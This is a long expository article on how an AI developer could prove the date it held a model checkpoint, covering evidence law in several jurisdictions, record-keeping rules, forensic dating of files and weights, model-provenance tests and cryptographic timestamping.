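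The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, meaning convincing fakes made with AI. Under the draft, as Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* (2026) describes it, the opponent would first have to make a threshold showing that AI had fabricated the evidence. The party offering the evidence would then have to prove that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than the one in Rule 901. The committee has not published this draft for comment. Baker Botts reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had encountered a deepfake challenge. Because the rule would apply only to AI fabrication, an undated memo forged without AI would still face the lower Rule 901 standard.

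### When the records no longer exist

Developers delete many records for innocent reasons. If the developer in the running case had saved its weights every hour during the 24-day run, the copies would have filled about 80 terabytes. Most companies would keep a few and delete the rest.

In US federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what happens when electronic information is gone. It applies only if all of these are true:

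- the party should have preserved the information because it was in a lawsuit or could expect one
- it failed to take reasonable steps to do so
- the information can't be restored or replaced from another source.

If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear evidence about the deletion. The harshest measures require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information. The judge may then presume that the lost information was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury to presume this, or decide the case against that party.

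The date of the deletion therefore matters. If the developer deleted its intermediate checkpoints in August 2025 under its normal storage policy, when nobody was threatening to sue, it has probably done nothing wrong under this rule. If it deleted them a week after a rival's lawyers wrote to say the model was stolen, it is in serious trouble. A developer should keep its deletion policy and the log of what the policy removed, because otherwise it may be unable to show which happened.

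The rule also covers information about a file, such as its dates, so an engineer who moves checkpoints to a new disk during a dispute can destroy evidence without deleting any files.

Another law, such as the EU's AI Act, may require a company to keep records. The committee that wrote Rule 37(e) noted that breaking such a requirement doesn't automatically mean the company failed in its duty to the court. The regulator can punish the breach separately.

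### Inventors who claim an early date

Courts have dealt with claims like the developer's most often in patent cases. For most of its history, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first, so inventors had a strong reason to claim early dates. Congress switched to a system based mainly on filing dates, starting with applications from 16 March 2013, but the old rules still govern disputes about older patents.

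Under those rules an inventor's own testimony can't prove an early date without other supporting evidence, which courts call *corroboration*. The Supreme Court had warned in the 1892 *Barbed Wire Patent* case that witnesses' memories of old events are unreliable, particularly when an interested party has prompted them.

Courts apply a "rule of reason" to corroboration, considering all the relevant evidence together to decide whether the inventor's account is credible. *Price v. Symsek* (1993) lists factors for judging a supporting witness, including how close the witness is to the inventor, whether the witness stands to gain, how much time has passed and how detailed the testimony is. The inventor doesn't need a separate document for every fact, but even under the rule of reason, some of the evidence must be independent of the inventor.

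In *Apator Miitors v. Kamstrup* (2018), undated papers failed to prove the date of an invention. Apator, a maker of ultrasonic flow meters, had to show that its inventor had thought of the invention before a competing patent application. It offered his testimony, emails and drawings. The emails were dated and their headers showed attachments, but nothing in them described the invention. Only the inventor's testimony identified the drawings as those attachments. The appeals court called this a catch-22 because Apator needed the papers to support the testimony and the testimony to make sense of the papers.

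In *Hybritech v. Monoclonal Antibodies* (1986), an appeals court credited laboratory notebooks that had been witnessed late. Hybritech relied on the notebooks to show when its researchers had developed a type of medical test. Careful laboratories have a second person sign each page soon after the work. Because witnesses had signed some of Hybritech's pages months later and others up to a year later, the trial judge gave the notebooks little value. The appeals court reversed him because researchers who hadn't done the experiments had signed within a reasonable time, and the delay didn't make the notebooks unbelievable.

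Hybritech's notebooks were dated records of continuing work, and other people had read them long before the lawsuit. In *Apator*, all the evidence traced back to one man. An AI developer could follow Hybritech's example with little effort by having someone from another team review and sign the checkpoint register every month. A year later, that signature would be stronger evidence than a detailed statement from the engineer who trained the model.

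The comparison with patent law has limits. Corroboration is a special requirement of that field, so in an ordinary civil case a US jury may believe an engineer's testimony about 30 July without any supporting document. A sketch can prove that an inventor had an idea, but a developer has to prove that it had a particular 140-gigabyte file, and no memo or notebook contains the weights.

### England, continental Europe and the EU courts

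An English civil court would admit the memo with little argument. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, a court can't exclude evidence just because it is hearsay. The Act lists factors that affect the weight of hearsay, including whether the author made the statement at the time of the events, whether anyone involved had a motive to misrepresent them, and whether the party relying on it could reasonably have called the author as a witness. If an officer of a business certifies that a document belongs to its records, the court can receive it without further proof.

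Often the parties don't dispute authenticity either. Under the Civil Procedure Rules, a party that receives a document through disclosure is taken to accept it as authentic unless it serves notice that it wants the document proved at trial. A regulator or rival that doubts the memo's authenticity therefore has to serve that notice in time. Disputes over authenticity can be very long, as in *COPA v Wright* (2024), where the judge found that Craig Wright had forged documents to support his claim to have invented Bitcoin.

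English commercial judges also tend to trust old documents more than witnesses. In *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), Mr Justice Leggatt wrote that a judge in a commercial case should place little, if any, reliance on witnesses' recollections of what people said in meetings and conversations, and should draw inferences from documents and known facts instead. A developer with a good register would be better off before such a judge than one relying on strong witnesses and an undated memo, even if the first developer's engineers remembered little.

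Civil-law courts, such as those of France and Germany, have no general ban on hearsay like the American one. German judges evaluate evidence freely under section 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure. A signed private document fully proves that the signer made the statement in it, but the judge still decides whether the statement is true. The memo in the running case is unsigned, so it doesn't fully prove even that its supposed author made the statements in it.

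Under article 1377 of the French Civil Code, a privately signed document has a legally certain date against outsiders only from the day someone registers it, the day one of its signatories dies, or the day an official document records its substance. The parties would find it hard to fake any of these events later. The rule covers documents such as contracts, so it could affect a dispute over when the developer bought its chips. A party can generally use any kind of evidence to prove facts such as the presence of a file on a server, and a few courts, including one in Marseille, have accepted blockchain timestamps.

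If the European Commission fines a developer under the AI Act, the case goes to the EU's own courts. They too evaluate evidence freely, and much of their experience comes from cartels, whose members have reason to leave documents undated and unsigned. In *FNCBV v Commission* (2006), a case about French beef, the court accepted that an undated or unsigned document can have value if its origin, probable date and contents are certain enough. EU judges also consider who wrote a document, for whom and in what circumstances, and they give more weight to one written close to the events. A developer therefore could not rely on leaving a memo undated to deny having had the model.

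### Auditors, drug makers and power companies

Regulators mostly avoid arguments about admissibility by requiring particular records in advance. A company that can't produce them may be in breach even if it did everything else correctly. None of the following rules applies to AI developers as such, but they come from industries where people have disputed for decades whether work was done on the day claimed.

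The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 1215* (2004) requires an audit file to be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to work out who did the work, who reviewed it, and when each finished. Auditors must keep the file for seven years, including any information that contradicts their final conclusions.

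The standard requires the auditor to assemble the final file within 14 days of releasing the report. The limit used to be 45 days, according to a notice from the SEC, the US securities regulator. After the deadline, the auditor may not remove anything but may add documents. Each addition must show the date it was added, the name of the person who prepared it and the reason for adding it. A revised version of the standard takes effect on 15 December 2026 and keeps these requirements.

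Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor whose file is incomplete needs "persuasive other evidence" to show that the work was done. An oral explanation alone doesn't count, though it can clarify written evidence. This is close to the patent courts' rule on corroboration, and stricter than the rule in US civil trials, where a jury can accept a witness's word alone.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires drug makers' electronic records to have secure audit trails that a computer generates and time-stamps, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. An *audit trail* is a history of who created, changed or deleted each entry and when. Changes must not hide earlier entries. People in the industry use the acronym ALCOA to say that a record should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate.

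The FDA doesn't enforce the audit-trail requirement in every case. It lets companies consider factors such as product safety and the risk to the records when deciding whether to use an audit trail, according to Zwetkow's *Understanding Audit Trail Requirements in Electronic GxP Systems* (2015). Companies must still follow other rules about documenting the date, time or order of events. According to Sidley's *US FDA Issues Final Guidance in Response to Continued Lapses* (2018), where a regulation specifies when a company must review certain data, such as before releasing a batch, the company should review the audit trail just as often.

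Companies have evaded these controls. Alston & Bird (2018) list examples that the FDA has cited in warning letters since 2014. Some companies had switched off their audit trails. Others had batch records signed by people who hadn't done the review, or entries for work that nobody had performed. An audit trail would record the correct time of such a false entry. An AI developer's audit trail could show that someone wrote "final checkpoint verified" at 16:05 on 30 July 2025, but not that anyone had verified the checkpoint or that it existed.

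Power companies in North America have to prove that they have complied over long periods with the grid reliability standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Each standard describes the evidence that an auditor can accept. Under CIP-002-5.1a, which covers how companies classify the computer systems that control the grid, acceptable evidence includes dated lists of those systems and dated records showing that a senior manager approved the classification. The manager has to approve it at least once every 15 months, so an undated approval is almost useless because the auditor couldn't tell whether it was late.

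Companies must keep this evidence for three years. If the last audit was more than three years ago, the auditor can ask for other evidence covering the whole period. A rule on AI compute could work the same way. A developer that had to report its chips every quarter would keep dated inventories. Twelve consistent inventories are harder to fake than one memo about 30 July, and an inspector could check whether the numbers fitted together over several years.

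### What happens to the undated memo

If the developer offered the memo in the shared folder in a US court to prove that it had the checkpoint on 30 July 2025, the engineer's testimony that she wrote it should be enough to authenticate it. The business-records exception would be harder to satisfy, because she wrote the memo once and on her own initiative. The memo would be more likely to qualify if she had written one for every finished model. Even then, the judge would have to find it more likely than not that she wrote this one at or near the time it describes.

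If the person who wrote the memo remembers the details, she can testify from memory, and the developer may not need the memo. If she no longer remembers them, the developer can have the memo read aloud as a record of what she once knew. But she must have written it while the matter was fresh in her mind, which again raises the question of when she wrote it.

When a developer's employee testifies, the regulator may accuse her of making the story up to help her employer. The developer could then offer a memo she wrote to show that she had given the same account earlier. The federal evidence rule, as the Supreme Court amended it in 2014, allows this kind of evidence, but under the Court's decision in *Tome v. United States* (1995), she must have made the earlier statement before she had a motive to lie. If the memo is undated, the developer needs other evidence to show when she wrote it.

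An email to another company could solve most of the problem. Suppose she sent the memo to her contact at the company that rents out the data centre, whose mailbox still has the message with a receipt time of 30 July 2025. If the attachment has the same hash as the memo in the folder, the memo existed by that day. This copy would come from a company with less reason to lie, and its own staff could explain how its mail system works. Apator also had emails, but it couldn't show what had been attached to them.

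A regulator following the audit rules would treat the memo as a late addition to the file. The developer should leave the memo unchanged and attach a note dated October 2026. The note should name the person adding the memo, explain where it came from and why it was missing, and refer to the email. An inspector used to drug companies would also want the folder's edit history, while a grid auditor would probably put the memo aside and ask for the dated log of the release store.

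The worst thing the developer could do is type "30 July 2025" at the top of the memo. Even if the engineer honestly remembers that date, the memo would then look like a record made in July 2025, when it was written in October 2026. If she added the date to influence a federal investigation, she could face up to 20 years in prison under a US law on falsifying records. Her honest explanation of the undated version would also become much harder to believe.

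Even with a firm date, the memo is better evidence for some of its claims than for others. The engineer knew the checkpoint was in the store because she had checked it herself, but she may have only heard from a colleague that the 10,000 chips were free. Records kept by the person who scheduled work on the chips would be better evidence for that claim.

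## Traces of age inside files and weights

A file's contents sometimes contradict the date its owner gives for it. *COPA v Wright*, the Bitcoin case from the previous section, shows how experts find such contradictions. Craig Wright, who had expertise in IT security, claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous author of the White Paper that introduced Bitcoin. He presented drafts and notes that he said predated the paper's publication on 31 October 2008. Like the developer in the running case, he had to show that he held certain files by a certain date.

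The Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA), an industry group, asked the High Court in London to declare that Wright was not Nakamoto. The judge did so after a trial in February and March 2024, and found that Wright had forged documents "on a grand scale" (Mellor, 2024, *COPA v Wright Judgment*).

COPA suspected more forgeries than one trial could cover. Wright's team estimated that COPA wanted to add around 400 allegations, according to the part of the judgment headed *The October application to plead further forgeries*. The judge let COPA pursue its original allegations, 20 more from its first list and 20 about documents that Wright produced later. In the High Court's *COPA v Wright Identity Issue Judgment Appendix* (2024), he found all of these allegations, some 40, proved. Several covered more than one file. Under the heading *COPA's Allegations of Forgery*, he also made a general finding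 that the other documents COPA had challenged, or its expert had found inauthentic, were not authentic.

### How the backdating came to light

Software stores *metadata* with most files, such as the author's name and the dates of creation and last change. Before the trial, one expert from each side jointly examined 47 of Wright's main documents. They agreed that 32 had manipulated dates or were unreliable for other reasons, according to *Developments in the expert evidence*.

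One of the forgeries was a disk image, a single file containing a copy of a computer's whole disk. Wright presented it as a time capsule from 31 October 2007. The High Court found that it had started as a genuine copy of a computer last shut down in July 2007. Wright had then added, changed and deleted files in it over three days in September 2023.

He had set his computer's clock to 31 October 2007 while doing this, so the most visible dates on the files looked right. But the original computer ran Windows XP, and the image contained a type of log that only later versions of Windows keep, with entries for 17 September 2023. Some files also appeared to have been created after they were last modified.

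Windows had also labelled each file with a number for the user account that created it, and resetting the clock does not change that number. More than 165,000 files, over 99% of the user documents, had the original account's number. Another 71 had a different number, including every newly produced document that supported Wright's claim.

COPA's expert then recovered two deleted versions of the image, which were 99.5% identical to the final one. The 0.5% that differed included earlier drafts of Wright's documents. In one draft, Wright had replaced the date of an article published in 2016 with a question mark. He had also changed "blockchains" to "hash chains", because "blockchains" would have looked out of place in 2007.

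Other documents relied on software that did not exist on their supposed dates. Wright claimed to have written the White Paper in LaTeX, a typesetting system, and produced source files to prove it. The files referred to 14 add-on packages that nobody could have used in 2009. Two other papers, supposedly from between 2004 and 2006, used a package that nobody had thought of until 2011. They also contained a template from Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. Pandoc's creator testified that the program's public code history showed the template dated from 2022.

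A statistics assignment supposedly written in 2005 contained hidden fragments of the White Paper, including a line break between "Gambler's" and "Ruin" that matched the published PDF. The expert concluded that someone had copied the passage from the PDF. A dissertation proposal supposedly from 2007 contained a hidden timestamp from the writing assistant Grammarly, dated 18 August 2019. Wright said that employees must have caused this by opening the file, but his own expert rejected the explanation.

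The judge was more cautious about handwritten minutes dated August 2007. Wright had written them on a printed pad, and the manufacturer's earliest proofs of that pad dated from November 2009. A web page raised some doubt about when the pad first went on sale, so the judge assumed in Wright's favour that it was available in 2008. He found that the minutes were forged because of Wright's other forgeries and the minutes' implausible contents, but wrote that it might have been unsafe to call them a forgery if they had stood alone. The strength of an anachronism as evidence depends on how well one can establish when the pad, font or software first existed.

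The judge also had evidence from outside the documents, including the electricity that Wright's 69 computers would have used.

### What Wright did after the first expert report

COPA served its expert's first report on 1 September 2023. *Service of Madden1, and further applications* notes that five more followed. After the first report, Wright said he had discovered better documents on old drives. All but one of the new documents that COPA challenged were in formats with little or no internal metadata, such as plain text. His original disclosure had contained no such files. The High Court concluded that he had learned the pitfalls of metadata from the report and switched to files that he thought contained less of it.

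The switch failed because Wright had kept his LaTeX files on Overleaf, an online editing service that recorded every change in a history he could not edit. Wright had claimed that no such metadata existed, but Overleaf's records showed that he created the main file as a blank document on 19 November 2023 and edited it at least 211 times by 1 December.

Mellor called most of the forgeries "clumsy" and recalled Wright saying at least twice that he would have done a much better job if he had wanted to forge a document. The case shows that experts can catch a careless forger who produces many documents, but not how often a careful one succeeds, because nobody counts undetected forgeries. A company that trains large AI models employs engineers who know exactly what their software writes to disk, and it would need to fake far fewer files.

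### The same search in a checkpoint

A checkpoint is usually a folder containing one or more large weight files, a small settings file and a tokenizer. The *tokenizer* cuts text into tokens using a fixed list of word fragments, called its vocabulary.

Weights files contain very little metadata. Safetensors, a common format, begins with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, but the header doesn't have to include a date. The settings file often reveals more. For example, the widely used Transformers library normally writes its own version number there. If that version was released in September 2025, somebody probably saved the file in or after that month.

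The settings file is plain text, so a forger can change the library's version number in seconds, and an early number proves almost nothing. A late number dates the copy rather than the training, because an honest developer may have saved its July model again in September with newer software. The developer could also have used a version of the library before its public release, particularly if its own engineers wrote the library.

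The tokenizer is harder to change because the weights depend on it. They include a row of numbers for each text fragment in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so if the developer swaps in a different vocabulary, the model reads the wrong rows and produces nonsense. The developer can reorder the fragments and rows together without harm, but to use different fragments it has to retrain at least part of the model. If a checkpoint that the developer claims to have had in July works only with a vocabulary that another company first published in September, the developer has to explain how it got the vocabulary. The other company may have shared it before publication, in which case both companies' emails should show that.

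The code that trained the model also has a history, usually kept in Git. Git stores each set of changes with a date and a hash that also covers the previous set. The date comes from the programmer's own computer and can be set to anything. But if someone rewrites an old entry, the hashes of all later entries change, and anyone who kept an earlier copy can see the difference. A developer that keeps the only copy can rewrite the whole history. If it uses an outside hosting service, that service may have its own record of when each change arrived.

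A cloud provider's storage records are probably the most useful of these traces. The provider's system records when a file arrived, and the customer can't edit the provider's internal copy of that record. The customer can still weaken the evidence by leaving detailed logging off, deleting the logs stored in its own account, or moving the file so that it gets a new date. Providers also delete old logs, so an investigator who asks in October 2026 about July 2025 may be too late. For developers that run their own data centres, such as Google, no outside provider holds these records.

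| Trace | What would contradict a date of 30 July 2025 | Can the developer edit it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File dates on its own server | A creation date in September | Yes, easily |
| File format and library version | A version that did not exist in July | Yes, by editing or re-saving the file |
| Tokenizer | Fragments from a vocabulary created later | Only by retraining part of the model |
| Code history on its own server | Training code first written in August | Yes, if nobody else has a copy |
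| Outside code host's records | The training code arriving in August | No |
| Cloud provider's internal storage records | The checkpoint arriving in September | No, but it can limit what the provider logs |

A developer could remove most of the traces inside the files by resaving the weights as a bare list of numbers. This would resemble Wright's switch to plain text. Honest developers convert checkpoints all the time, so the conversion would not be suspicious by itself, but it would be if the developer made it only after an inspector reported what was wrong with the earlier, more detailed files.

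### What a model knows

The weights also contain traces of the training text. A model that reliably answers questions about an unpredictable event must have finished training after the event, which sets an earliest possible date for the weights. The developer can't remove this evidence by editing a file header.

Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Anchorage, Alaska, on 15 August 2025. Their governments announced the meeting only a week earlier. Suppose a developer says it held a checkpoint on 30 July, but the checkpoint can give the date and place of the meeting. Either the developer finished this checkpoint later than it claims, or it trained the July model further and is presenting the newer file as the old one. Correct answers about the meeting can't show which happened.

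An examiner should run the checkpoint on a computer without internet access, because many AI products look up recent news while answering. The examiner should also remove the developer's hidden instructions to the model, which may contain recent facts. One correct answer could be a lucky guess. But if the examiner asks 20 unrelated questions about August 2025, each with four answers that would have looked equally likely in July, a model that is only guessing has about a 1 in 260,000 chance of getting 15 or more right.

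The four answers are rarely equally likely. A July model might predict the winner of an August football match from the teams' earlier results. The examiner can ask the same questions of other models that independent records date to before August. If those models also get 15 right, the questions were too easy.

A model's ignorance of later events is much weaker evidence. Developers collect and clean text before training, so the training data for a model they finish in September may end in March. Even when the data includes recent months, it may contain too little about them for the model to answer reliably, because people keep writing about an event for years after it happens. A developer can also deliberately filter out recent text, or train the model to say it doesn't know.

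In the running case, the model's inability to answer questions about August 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the developer's checkpoint is old. An examiner also should not rely on a model's output about its own *knowledge cut-off*, the date when its training data ends, because that output may repeat an instruction from the developer or text about another model.

### Which training run a model came from

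If a rival claims that the developer's model is a copy of the rival's, one way to trace the weights' origin is to use the order in which the original developer fed texts to the model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which Alice trains a model and Bob uses a modified copy. Alice can't see Bob's weights, but she can send his model text and find out what probability it assigns to each token.

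Language models partly memorise their training texts, and they tend to memorise texts from later in training better. If Bob's model predicts texts from late in Alice's training run slightly better than earlier ones, it probably descends from that run. Developers normally shuffle their texts at random before training, so a model that Bob trained independently would not show this trend, even if he used the same texts, as their order would be different.

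Some texts are easier to predict than others in any order, so Alice can correct for this with a reference model that she knows is unrelated. For each text she calculates:

score = log(probability under Bob's model) − log(probability under the reference model)

She then ranks the texts by score and by their position in training, and measures the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is usually tiny. For unmodified models with about 7 billion parameters, Kuditipudi and colleagues found correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Such a weak trend is convincing only with many texts, because the test statistic for *n* texts is roughly the correlation multiplied by √*n*. With 10,000 texts, a correlation of 0.01 gives a value of 1, and a value at least that high happens by chance about one time in six. With a million texts, the same correlation gives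 10, which has a probability below 1 in 10²³ of happening by chance.

This probability, called a *p-value*, is how often unrelated models would produce a result at least this strong. It is not the probability that Bob is innocent. Because Alice shuffled her texts at random, she can calculate the p-value exactly, without assumptions about what the texts were. If an investigator tests 1,000 unrelated models and accuses only those with a p-value below 1 in 100 million, the chance of any false accusation is about 1 in 100,000.

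The experiments used models from two openly documented families, Pythia and OLMo. These models had 1 to 12 billion parameters and were trained on 300 billion to 4 trillion tokens. The researchers tested more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from these originals. The p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million in all but six cases.

Among the 29 Pythia derivatives, the four weakest results all came from models of the smallest size tested, 1.4 billion parameters. Three of those four had become much worse at predicting ordinary text than the model they came from. Bob can therefore sometimes hide a model's origin by retraining it heavily, but in these three cases the retraining also damaged the model.

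The signal also survived further training, although Alice needed more text to detect it. One OLMo model had trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first pass through the data. Using 64 million tokens of test text, Alice could still detect the order of that first pass with a p-value below 1 in 10 billion. For a second OLMo model, which had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, the evidence was much weaker but still significant, with a p-value below 1 in 10,000 using 256 million tokens of test text.

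The test also revealed an apparent mistake in the documentation of a widely used Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. According to the documentation, its makers trained it on a version of the dataset without duplicate texts, but its behaviour matched the order of the texts in the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). Such a test is useful even when nobody suspects a developer of lying, because honest training records can be wrong.

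### When there is only text to examine

Alice may have no access to Bob's model, only to text she suspects it wrote. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried counting how many eight-token phrases in Bob's text also appear in each part of Alice's training data. If Bob used her model, more of the matches should come from parts used later in training.

Linking text to a model this way takes a very large amount of text. With 19.2 million tokens from an unmodified Pythia checkpoint, the median p-value was about 0.0003. It rose to 0.04 after 10% more training and to 0.29, which is no evidence, after 43% more. No social media account writes that much, though the method might help estimate how much of the text on a whole platform comes from one model.

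Another method needs only a few hundred tokens but takes much more computing time. Alice repeats the last part of her training run several times with the texts in different orders, then checks whether her original model assigns Bob's text a higher probability than the retrained versions do. In small experiments with 3-million-parameter models, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. But the method lost its statistical power once Bob had fine-tuned his copy on about 1% as many documents as Alice used for training. In a dispute about a commercial model, a court would do better to order access to the model itself.

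### Whether two models share an origin

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test whether two models started from separate random weights. An inspector who has both models' weights can run the test without anyone's training data.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units with their own weights. The numbering of the units is arbitrary because training starts from random values. Unit 5 in one model usually remains similar to unit 5 in a fine-tuned copy, but there is no reason to expect this in an independently trained model. The test pairs the units of one model with the most similar units of the other and checks whether paired units have the same number. It then combines the results from all layers into a single p-value.

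The researchers compared 21 public models with the same architecture as Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 had a common origin, and the test identified all of them. Their p-values were below 10⁻³⁰⁷, about the smallest number the software could represent. For four unrelated pairs reported in the paper, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.88, consistent with chance.

Further training hardly weakened this signal. One of the related models, Llemma, had trained on another 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of the original Llama 2 run. In the running case, the same share would be 9 trillion tokens. The method also worked on models as large as the one in the running case. It showed that Miqu, a leaked 70-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, shared an origin with Meta's Llama 2 of the same size.

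Comparing the two models' answers would have been much less reliable. Meta made CodeLlama from Llama 2, but on one standard measure, Llama 2's predictions were closer to those of two independently trained models than to CodeLlama's.

A thief who knows about the test can easily defeat this version by renumbering the units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged but means the pairs no longer follow the numbering. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version that pairs the units twice, using two different sets of weights in the same layer. Renumbering changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree in related models.

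The second version also works on models with different designs, but it has no mathematical guarantee about the rate of false accusations. The researchers checked it on the 141 unrelated pairs among the 21 models, and its results were spread about as evenly as real p-values would be. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starts and compared them at four stages, getting scores of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. Many scientists would treat 0.03 as significant, although the two models were unrelated. A court should therefore demand a far stricter threshold, which would still identify all the related pairs tested, since they scored near 10⁻³⁰⁸ or lower.

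The researchers also tried to fool the second version of the test by replacing a layer's main block of weights with a new one trained from scratch to imitate it. They did this separately for each of a model's 32 layers, and the test detected the connection every time. They acknowledge that they can't list every way to hide the connection.

Both versions miss *distillation*, a form of copying in which a company trains a new model on another model's answers. The new model starts from its own random weights, so it passes both as independent even if the developer built it largely from a rival's outputs.

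### From ancestry to a date

Finding a common origin doesn't show which model came first. Either party may have copied the other's model, or both may have started from the same public model. To date the models, the parties also need a reliable date for at least one of them.

If a customer publicly released a fine-tuned model on 1 August 2025, and the order test shows that it came from the developer's training run, the run must have produced a usable checkpoint by that date. This latest-date proof works even if the developer has lost its own July files. It doesn't show that the customer started from the final checkpoint, because one saved a week earlier would have nearly the same imprint.

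The order of the training texts can also prove that a model is no older than a certain date. If the developer chose the order at random on 1 July, no model with the imprint of that order can be older than 1 July. The developer would have to show when it chose the order and that it had not used the same one before.

The developer must also be willing to reveal its training data, which many companies refuse to do because of copyright claims and competition. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of it, such as the order in which the model saw Wikipedia articles. A neutral expert could then run the test without seeing the rest.

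But the test is valid only if the order is genuine. A dishonest developer with access to a rival's model could measure how well that model predicts a million public texts, sort them from least to most predictable, and present the list as its own training order. The correlation would look extremely strong, even though the developer never trained anything on those texts. A court should therefore ask for evidence that the developer had fixed the order before it could use the rival's model.

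## Cryptographic timestamps and public logs

A developer can show that it had chosen its training order or finished its checkpoint by a certain day if it had a hash of that order or checkpoint timestamped at the time. Timestamping costs very little, and the weights stay on the developer's own machines. The hard parts are deciding what to hash and, a year or more later, connecting the hash to the model in dispute.

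### From 140 gigabytes to 32 bytes

The simplest method is to run the checkpoint's files directly through SHA-256. At a gigabyte a second, that takes a little over two minutes. But developers usually split a large checkpoint into dozens of files, and if an engineer later divides the same weights into 20 files instead of 30, every hash changes. Hashing the weight values themselves avoids this.

The weights come in blocks called *tensors*. A model with 70 billion parameters typically has several hundred. The developer puts them in a fixed order, for instance alphabetically by name. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes hashing all the tensors together with SHA-256 in such an order or, for large models, hashing each layer separately. Separate hashes are more practical because many machines can share the work, and if a disk error damages one tensor, the others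 still match. The developer should hash each tensor together with its name, shape and number format, because the same bytes can mean different things in a different layout.

A Merkle tree combines these hashes into one. A program joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this with the results until only one hash, the *root*, is left. Changing one bit in one tensor changes the root. The root is a SHA-256 hash, so it takes up 32 bytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the weights.

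The developer can then do the same with many checkpoints. If it saved 1,000 in July across all its projects, the first round of joining leaves 500 hashes, the second leaves 250, and the tenth leaves one root for the whole month.

The developer can later show that the final checkpoint was among the 1,000, without revealing the other 999, by supplying the neighbouring hash from each round. The verifier hashes the checkpoint, joins the result to the first neighbour, hashes the pair, and repeats this with each remaining neighbour. If the last result equals the stamped root, the checkpoint was in the tree. The developer has to supply 10 hashes, or 320 bytes, and would have to supply 20 hashes for a million checkpoints.

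A published hash can reveal more than the developer intends. Adams and colleagues point out that two timestamps on the same data contain the same hash, so anyone who sees both can guess that they refer to the same file. The developer can prevent this by combining each checkpoint's hash with a secret random number, hashing the result, and putting that new hash in the tree. This also stops anyone with a copy of the weights from matching it to a published hash. The developer must keep the random number to be able to prove anything about the checkpoint.

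### Who vouches for the date

The developer now needs somebody else to date the root, usually a timestamp authority, which signs hashes together with the time. In Adams and colleagues' protocol, the developer sends the root, the name of the hash function and preferably a fresh random number. The authority checks that it knows the hash function and that the hash has the right length, but doesn't examine the hash further. It returns a signed *token* containing the hash, the time, a serial number and any random number the developer sent. The random number shows that the token isn't a replay of an older one.

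*Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets a baseline accuracy of one second or better for timestamp tokens. The tokens use Coordinated Universal Time, so an engineer in California who requests one at 6 pm on 30 July gets one dated 1 am on 31 July. She would miss a legal deadline set for the end of 30 July in Brussels.

A token can also include a margin of error for its time. Two developers usually can't prove who timestamped their model first unless the times differ by more than the two margins combined. An authority can promise that the times on its own tokens follow the order in which it issued them, but that doesn't help if the developers used different authorities.

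The opponent has to trust the authority's clock and its honesty. If the authority took a bribe in October to sign a token dated July, the token would still look valid. In 1991, Haber and Stornetta proposed linking each token to earlier ones, so that a backdated token wouldn't fit into the chain.

Public append-only logs work in a similar way. The operator adds each new hash to a growing Merkle tree and regularly publishes a signed root covering every entry. If the operator later inserts an entry for July, it can no longer prove that the new tree extends the old one, so anyone who kept a root from July can detect the change. This check fails if nobody kept a root, or if the operator shows one tree to the developer and another to everyone else. Independent monitors who save and compare the roots make both failures much less likely.

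A blockchain such as Bitcoin is a log that no single operator controls. The developer, or a service acting for many customers, puts the root into a transaction. Thousands of computers keep copies of the chain, and each block contains the hash of the previous one. To insert a root into a block from July, a forger would have to redo the computing work for that block and every block since, faster than the rest of the network adds new ones.

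Blockchain timestamps are much less precise. New Bitcoin blocks appear about every ten minutes on average, and the network's rules allow a block's stated time to be wrong by an hour or two. An error of that size would matter for an order that takes effect at 5:21 pm, but it hardly matters for a claim about 30 July unless the developer stamped the checkpoint late that evening.

| Route | Who could falsify the date | Precision of the time | What the developer must keep |
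| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timestamp authority | The authority, or anyone who steals its key | About a second | The token and the certificates needed to check it |
| Public log | The operator, if nobody else keeps old roots | Often seconds, by the operator's clock | The path to the log's root, and the signed root |
| Bitcoin | Someone with more computing power than the rest of the network | An hour or two | The path to the transaction, and the block's number |

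The developer can use all three for the same 32 bytes. It should also keep the program that ordered and hashed the tensors, because a verifier who doesn't know the exact procedure may be unable to reproduce the root from the weights.

### When keys leak and hash functions age

Suppose that in February 2026 a thief steals the signing key of the authority that stamped the developer's checkpoint. The thief, or a paying customer, can now make tokens with any date. Adams and colleagues conclude that nobody can then trust any token signed with that key, including the genuine ones from July.

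If the authority kept a record of every token it issued, a verifier can tell a genuine token from a forged one by checking whether the developer's token is in that record. The developer could also have obtained a second token from a different authority in July. This costs almost nothing, and a forger would then need both authorities' signing keys.

A timestamping authority can make its tokens invalid even if nobody steals its key. When it retires a key, it revokes the certificate and should give a reason. If it says the key was replaced, older tokens remain valid. If it gives no reason, verifiers must treat every token signed with that key as invalid. A developer should therefore check periodically that its tokens are still valid.

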